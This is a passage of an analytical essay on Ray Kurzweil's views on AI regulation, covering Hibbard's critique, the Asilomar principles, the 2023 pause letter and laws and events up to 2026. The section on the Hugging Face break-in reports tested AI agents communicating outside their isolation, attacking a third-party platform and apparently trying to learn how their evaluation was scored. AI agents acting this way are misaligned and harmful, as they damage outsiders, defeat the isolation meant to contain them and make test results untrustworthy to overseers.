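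Kurzweil's 2024 approval of early regulation is mostly a change of emphasis, but his support for laws written specifically for AI is new. The rules he discussed in detail in 2005 concerned medicine and nanotechnology.

The 2005 book claims both that regulation has no measurable effect on technology and that slow drug approval causes a million deaths a year. These claims seem to conflict, but Kurzweil can reconcile them by saying that rules delay particular treatments without slowing the overall trend. The same distinction matters for his later argument against a pause.

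### Hibbard's objections

Bill Hibbard saw the main weakness of the 2005 argument within weeks of the book's publication, twelve years before he refused to sign the Asilomar principles. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) quotes the claim that AI will reflect our values because it will be us, and asks, "But which of us?" His answer is the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later if the wealthy and powerful allow it. Without regulation, he expected AI to extend military and economic competition until the intelligence gap between some people and others was larger than the current gap between people and their pets. He wanted the public to have a choice about this before it happened.

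Hibbard added that the same argument would excuse nuclear weapons from regulation, since they too were built and are controlled by "us". Surely, he argued, Kurzweil did not think an open market would have handled those weapons better than secretive government programmes. Hibbard also cited a New York Times article of 17 October 2005 in which Kurzweil and Joy argued against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. He asked why AI, which he considered more dangerous, should be left to the market if secrecy was right for a virus.

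Kurzweil could have replied that withholding one genome is a narrow restriction of the kind he accepted in the book, whereas there is no single recipe for intelligence that a government could withhold. That explains why AI would be harder to control, but not why governments shouldn't try. Hibbard noticed that chapter 9 considers only whether regulation would slow technology, not whether AI needs it.

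Hibbard also rejected the claim on page 424 about greater intelligence. He argued that a more intelligent machine will get around a barrier only if it wants to, so designers should build machines that do not want to. He added that compliant AIs could help to detect and eliminate the others. Kurzweil already partly agreed with this last idea, saying in the questions and answers on the book that protection against a pathological AI would have to come from "a yet more intelligent AI". Asked what happens if that AI is also unfriendly, he replied that history favours the more intelligent civilisation, but this does not help if the more intelligent side is the unfriendly one.

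The 2024 book and essay meet some of these objections. Hibbard was puzzled that the 2005 book described disaster scenarios for genetics and nanotechnology but not for AI. According to the Cato Institute's review, the 2024 book divides AI's dangers into misuse and two kinds of misalignment. Kurzweil's newer focus on alignment is also close to Hibbard's point about motives, though he does not mention Hibbard in the essay.

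Kurzweil only partly answers the question "Which of us?" He calls for AI's powers to be widely distributed but doesn't say how to achieve this. In 2005 he had relied on falling prices. He estimated that new technology took about ten years to spread from rich early buyers to nearly everyone, and predicted that this lag would shrink to two or three years by the mid-2020s. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as he also assumed, a ten-year lag is a thousandfold disadvantage and a three-year lag an eightfold one. The shorter lag would be real progress on access, but an eightfold lead can still be decisive in a war, and cheap access gives users no say in what developers train a system to do.

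In 2024, Kurzweil still leaves the comparison with nuclear weapons largely unanswered. He welcomes regulation of AI but does not propose anything like the controls on fissile material.

### From the 2014 essay to the 2017 talk

TIME published *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence* on 19 December 2014, after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that AI could threaten civilisation. A good part of the 2024 essay comes from that article. In the paragraph that contains the market argument, the first half follows the 2005 book, and the second half, which begins "We are already a human-machine civilization", follows the 2014 article. Kurzweil therefore ranked human governance first more than two years before the 2017 Asilomar conference and cannot have acquired that view there.

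In 2014 Kurzweil reassured readers that AI was already "in 1 billion or 2 billion hands", because people everywhere had smartphones. By 2024 he described wide distribution of AI as something to "work toward". The later version is better, since owning a phone does not give people control over the companies that build the AI.

Kurzweil was also more hopeful about technical measures in 2014 than in 2005. He suggested clearly defining the mission of each AI program and building in encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use. These safeguards target human misuse, so his suggestion is consistent with his view that a superior intelligence would escape its restrictions. But in 2005 he had warned that people break this kind of encryption, as they had with copied music files.

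His model for this was the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, whose guidelines, he wrote, had prevented any significant problems for 39 years. He repeated the account in a talk recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. PJ Media's *Google Exec* (2017) dates it to 3 November 2017. In the talk, he put the number of people harmed by abuse of biotechnology at zero. That figure covers only harm from abuse; in 2005 he had written about a "handful of well-publicized casualties" in gene therapy.

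In the talk, ten months after Asilomar, an audience member from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, asked what technologists should do about existential risks. Kurzweil mentioned the set of ethics "which we all signed off on" and added, "A lot of them are somewhat vague." He did not mind much, because the 1975 guidelines had also begun vaguely and had gained "more teeth and more specificity" over time. Earlier in the talk he had said that ethical guidelines in biotechnology had often become law and that this was "the goal". So he regarded the principles as a first draft of binding rules, which is a more demanding view than most of their text requires. He rejected proposals to ban AI or slow it down as "really not the right approach".

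He had not changed his position on the central problem since 2005. He told the audience twice that intelligence is "inherently uncontrollable". He said the best plan is to avoid having a more powerful entity bent on one's destruction, and the next best is to have an even more intelligent AI on one's own side. His strategy, which he admitted was "not foolproof", was for people to practise the values they would like future society to have. His optimism about technical alignment therefore emerged between this conference talk and the 2024 book.

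When the moderator of the talk suggested rules on open data or a publicly funded AI, Kurzweil answered that open-source data and algorithms were generally a good idea, and praised Google for releasing its TensorFlow software. His answer makes it more likely that by distributing AI's powers, he means in 2024 both sharing the technology's benefits and giving open access to the technology itself, which is riskier.

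### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter quotes Asilomar principle 20, on the care and resources that advanced AI needs, and then states that "this level of planning and management is not happening". Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it.

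The signers argued that labs were racing to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. They thought developers should build powerful systems only once they have good reason to expect positive effects and manageable risks, and that unelected technology leaders should not make that choice for everyone. They wanted a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", with a government moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit, while other AI research continued.

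In April, Kurzweil (2023) explained in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* why he had not signed the open letter calling for a pause. He wrote that the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" was "too vague to be practical". He argued that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not, and that a pause would hold back progress in medicine, education, renewable energy and many other fields. He cited his part in the Asilomar conference as proof that he took safety seriously, and said that the signers' concerns could be met "in a more tailored way".

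The first objection is correct. The letter gives no measure of power, but a limit on the computation used in training would have easily fixed this. Kurzweil does not mention a vaguer part of the letter, the requirement that the protocols make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody knew how to show that in 2023, so a pause until someone did could have lasted a very long time.

The coordination problem is Kurzweil's best argument. The signers foresaw it, so they asked for verification and for every key actor to take part, but their letter contains no plan for bringing in a foreign government that refuses. Some critics added that OpenAI was ahead at the time, so the limit would mainly have stopped the leader while its rivals caught up. Supporters replied that very few organisations could train a model above that limit in 2023, so a pause was easier to enforce then than it would be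 later. Kurzweil's objection is strong against a voluntary pause by a few labs but much weaker against the verified pause the signers requested.

His point about lost benefits needs numbers that he does not give. Existing systems would have stayed in use, so the loss would have been a delay in whatever only a stronger model could do. The size of that loss depends on whether such models would soon cure diseases. Someone who fears for civilisation's survival, as Kurzweil says he does, also has to weigh the loss against any reduction in the risk to civilisation.

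Kurzweil had used much the same arguments against relinquishment in 2005, before he joined Google, so the company's commercial interest in the outcome does not explain his position. His refusal also fits the test he set that year, because the proposed moratorium was temporary but not well defined. He had never recommended a moratorium on AI. After listing his measures for the other technologies in 2005, he wrote that they would be inadequate for strong AI.

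His use of Asilomar as a model is harder to reconcile with his refusal to sign. The 1975 conference followed a halt to the experiments in question. Kurzweil described that halt in the 2005 book, but in 2014, in the 2017 talk and in the 2024 essay he left it out and credited only the guidelines. The signers could fairly say that they were asking for the whole precedent, including the halt. Kurzweil could answer that the biologists of 1974 were a small community with mostly public funding, and that no company or army stood to gain by ignoring them.

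None of the 23 principles mentions a pause, and one that did would probably not have won 90% support. Principle 20 requires care in proportion to the stakes, so it supports a pause only if labs are not taking enough care and stopping would help them do so. Principle 5, on races between developers, somewhat better supports the signers of the pause letter because it describes the behaviour they complained of. Principle 23 could support Kurzweil's position, since delay withholds benefits from humanity, but it does not specify how soon those benefits should arrive.

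Kurzweil therefore broke no commitment when he declined to sign. But principle 20 still committed him to wanting some other way of getting adequate care from the labs, and his reply did not explain his "more tailored" approach. He came closest to explaining it in an essay the following year, where he recommended alignment research and regulation that improves with experience.

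## How Kurzweil's claims compare with later law, company decisions and AI incidents

Four claims in Kurzweil's 2024 essay are specific enough to check against later events. He wrote that two of the Asilomar principles had influenced AI companies and the US government, that military powers would have strong incentives to race for superintelligence, that restricting any fundamental AI capability is very difficult, and that market acceptance gives developers reason to make AI beneficial.

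### Principles 7 and 8 in Washington

Kurzweil found principles 7 and 8 "closely reflected" in the eight voluntary commitments AI companies made in July 2023 (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023) and in President Biden's order of 30 October (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The table pairs each clause of the two principles with the passages that seem closest to it. These pairings are inferences, because Kurzweil does not say which passages he means.

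| Clause | Voluntary commitments | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| 7: "If an AI system causes harm" | Testing before release; no duty to investigate harm afterwards | A system for recording clinical errors that harm patients |
| 7: "it should be possible to ascertain why" | Research on interpretability | Analysis of those records, to prevent further harm |
| 8: "judicial decision-making" | Nothing | A report on AI in sentencing, parole and bail |
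| 8: an explanation "auditable by a competent human authority" | Nothing | Auditing of the logic behind decisions on public benefits |

The commitments match principle 7 only loosely. Principle 7 calls for systems whose failures people can explain, while the companies promised to advance research on interpretability, working out how a system reaches its decisions. Most of the other pledges apply before or at release, such as having testers attack a model and publishing reports on its limitations. None of the eight commitments mentions courts, so Kurzweil is wrong to find principle 8 in them.

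Their scope also raises a problem for Kurzweil. Where they refer to particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 as one example of that frontier. Three months earlier, he had rejected almost the same threshold in the pause letter as too vague. He could reply that a vague threshold does less damage in a promise than in a ban.

The executive order comes closer. It required the health department to set up a programme within a year to record clinical errors caused by AI and learn from them, which is roughly principle 7 for hospitals. Principle 8 is split between two passages. The passage on criminal justice required the Attorney General to report on the use of AI and recommend safeguards, but it did not require anyone to explain a decision to the person it affects. The audit wording is in a passage on benefits, which required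 the Secretary of Agriculture to issue guidance letting officials check "the logic used to arrive at an individual decision" when an applicant appealed. That would have given families refused food aid something like the protection of principle 8.

"Closely reflected" is therefore too strong, and even a close match would not prove influence. The order's rules for federal agencies draw on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk framework from the government's standards institute. Patrick Lin had described the Asilomar list as a consolidation of earlier ones, including one from the White House, so some of the resemblance may come from common sources.

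President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The Department of Justice's report on criminal justice, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), is dated 3 December 2024, five weeks after the deadline and seven weeks before the revocation.

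### Endorsements and binding laws

California's legislature has endorsed the Asilomar principles twice. The first resolution passed unanimously in August 2018, and its sponsor, Kevin Kiley, told the Future of Life Institute that it would help reinforce the state's "competitive edge" in AI. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) contains the text of the second, from June 2023, which reprints all 23 principles and supports them as "guiding values". The second resolution's only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to its author.

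The state's binding law on advanced AI is a separate measure, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes a similar law that takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. That law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

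The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

These laws would have given Kurzweil better examples than the ones he chose. Incident reporting is a first step towards principle 7, since nobody can explain a failure that the developer has kept secret. The nearest counterpart to principle 8 is the EU's AI Act, which classes systems that help judges interpret facts and law as high-risk and requires documentation and human oversight for them. Those requirements have not taken effect, because an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into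 Force* (July 2026). It is only an inference that the Asilomar principles influenced any of these laws. Influence is most likely in California, where the legislature endorsed the principles before it passed SB 53.

Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that the key question about regulation was how quickly policymakers could learn and adapt. US policymakers have since pursued several approaches at once. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal to suspend state AI laws while Congress builds on existing federal programmes. By September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also override state laws. The blocking power would be stronger than anything in the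 three state laws, but if Congress overrode those laws and then enforced the replacement weakly, developers would face fewer obligations than they do now.

### Military rivalry and human control

Kurzweil's doubts about principle 18 have held up so far. Nine years after Asilomar, governments were still discussing when to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, six governments co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for talks on a legally binding instrument, the Future of Life Institute reported. They wanted the talks to start that November at the review conference of the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The slow pace fits Kurzweil's explanation that no country wants to give up a weapon its enemy may keep, though the pace alone is not proof of that motive.

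The United States and China have made some progress on a looser commitment. According to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026), the American government planned in October 2026 to propose a joint system for warning of AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's account, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

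Kurzweil's objection to the phrase "human control" applies here, since an officer can be "involved" in a decision and still leave most of it to the system. The reported agreement doesn't limit any weapon or give either side a way to verify the other's compliance. It may still be useful, because both governments have now publicly accepted that some control is desirable, and later negotiators can try to define that control.

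A group of experts had attempted such a definition in April 2026, at the same conference grounds in Pacific Grove. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles that followed a meeting of more than 100 people. Under the second, AI must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons". People must be able to review and override its outputs even under severe time pressure, and both civilian and military authorities must be able to audit its data and logic. New command systems should enter service only if they are shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use.

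These rules partly settle how much discretion a defensive system should have, a question Kurzweil left open. Such a system must not launch a nuclear weapon or cause anyone else to, but the principle is less clear about a system that shoots down missiles with conventional weapons. Another of the seven recommends using AI to monitor and verify nuclear and biological activities, and verification was missing from Kurzweil's account of arms races.

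The organisers reused the place, name and format of the 2017 conference, but this time the conference secretariat adopted the principles after hearing from participants, without requiring a 90% vote. Like the 2017 principles, the new ones are not binding. All seven headings contain the word "must", which was rare in the 2017 list. The lack of a vote may explain the firmer wording, although the narrower subject also makes such wording easier.

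### Attempts to slow development

Kurzweil objected to the proposed 2023 pause because those who stopped might fall far behind those who did not. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than a pause and published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The same month the institute reported that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, similar to the regulation of medicines. The statement does worse than the pause letter by Kurzweil's 2023 standard, because "superintelligence" is a vaguer threshold than GPT-4 and the prohibition has no end date. However, a short statement of aims leaves such details to lawmakers.

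No government adopted the prohibition. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, published an essay arguing for a slowdown across the leading companies, and President Trump rejected calls for greater oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in* (2026). Amodei then acted alone, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

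The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay at one leading company would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay itself. This is the best evidence so far for Kurzweil's objection. The forecasters have no obvious motive to understate the effect of slowdowns, since the group's Daniel Kokotajlo advocates a much longer one, called "Plan A". According to Rodriguez and Cox's notes on his 80,000 Hours Podcast interview, the plan would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development.

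Kokotajlo can accept the estimate and still reject Kurzweil's conclusion. If a delay at one company achieves little because the others continue, that is a reason for all of them to delay, as the signers of the pause letter had asked. The estimate does not show how much a joint delay would achieve or whether anyone could arrange one.

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories coordinate by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and laboratories would show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. As a yardstick, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, predicting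 the next piece of text is as hard for the model as guessing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better.

A number of this kind would address Kurzweil's complaint about vagueness if it measured the right thing. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic doubted that it did. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Gaming is the more serious problem for an agreement between rivals, because each would have to trust the others' figures.

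The two competitors published proposals on the same day and began to compare measurements within the week, which is more cooperation than one would expect from Kurzweil's argument. But neither has accepted a binding limit, and a deal between them would not cover companies in other countries. The new laws do not settle the matter either, because Kurzweil's claim was about restricting development. The EU can keep a model off its market, but the company can continue to develop it.

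### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

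Market acceptance offered no protection here because the harm occurred during testing, before customers could refuse the product. The company harmed had not agreed to take part in the test. A developer can also use a model internally for months without selling it. The market-acceptance argument does not apply to that period, when the newest and least understood systems are in use.

Kurzweil's best reply is that the incident harmed OpenAI too. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Buyers who handle sensitive data will also have noticed the incident, and every competitor now has a commercial reason to isolate its tests better. Kurzweil could add that developers test for hacking ability partly because they could not sell a dangerous model, so the evaluation itself resulted partly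 from market pressure.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, but a state government brought the lawsuit, so it supports Kurzweil's view that institutions matter most and gives little support to the argument from the market. Damages and lost reputation also come after the harm, which is tolerable for a break-in but makes them useless against a catastrophe. Even the legal remedy has gaps. The European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic by December, according to Reuters, but The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the AI Act's research exemption covered such tests.

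The incident is more encouraging for principle 7. METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. So people could find out, at least roughly, why the system had done harm. This does not refute Kurzweil's Go example, because these agents were not superintelligent and their motive was easy to understand.

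The motive also shows a kind of danger that customers would find hard to detect. A system that works out how its tests are scored can do well on them for reasons unrelated to how it will behave later. Because buyers rely on such tests, market acceptance is only as reliable as the test results.

### Kurzweil's statements since the book

Kurzweil's public remarks have changed little. In October 2024 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him whether self-improving AI would set off a sudden intelligence explosion. He answered "No, but it's going to be exponential", according to LifeArchitect's transcript. This may explain why principle 22, on controls for self-improving systems, plays no part in his essay, since someone who expects steady acceleration will expect more time to notice and correct mistakes.

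At an event in Barcelona in March 2025, the moderator asked why a superintelligence would not turn hostile. Kurzweil said he was "not totally optimistic" and mentioned superpowers that might use the technology to control people, the danger he had raised at Asilomar. When the moderator asked directly whether people would lose control of these systems, Kurzweil replied that information was becoming more positive and that earlier concerns had been overcome. His main example throughout the event was that models were making fewer factual errors. His reply did not answer the question, because a system can be accurate about the world and still act against its operators' wishes, as the agents at Hugging Face did the following year.

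He was equally reassuring at MIT in October 2025, when he accepted an alumni award. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports that he said the threats of AI are real and must be taken seriously, and added, "I think we are doing that." He repeated his drone example and his claim of a moral imperative to realise the technology's promise while controlling its peril. In the 2024 essay, he had supported a similar assurance with examples of government action. The MIT News article reports no such examples, and Trump had revoked Biden's order by the time of the lecture.
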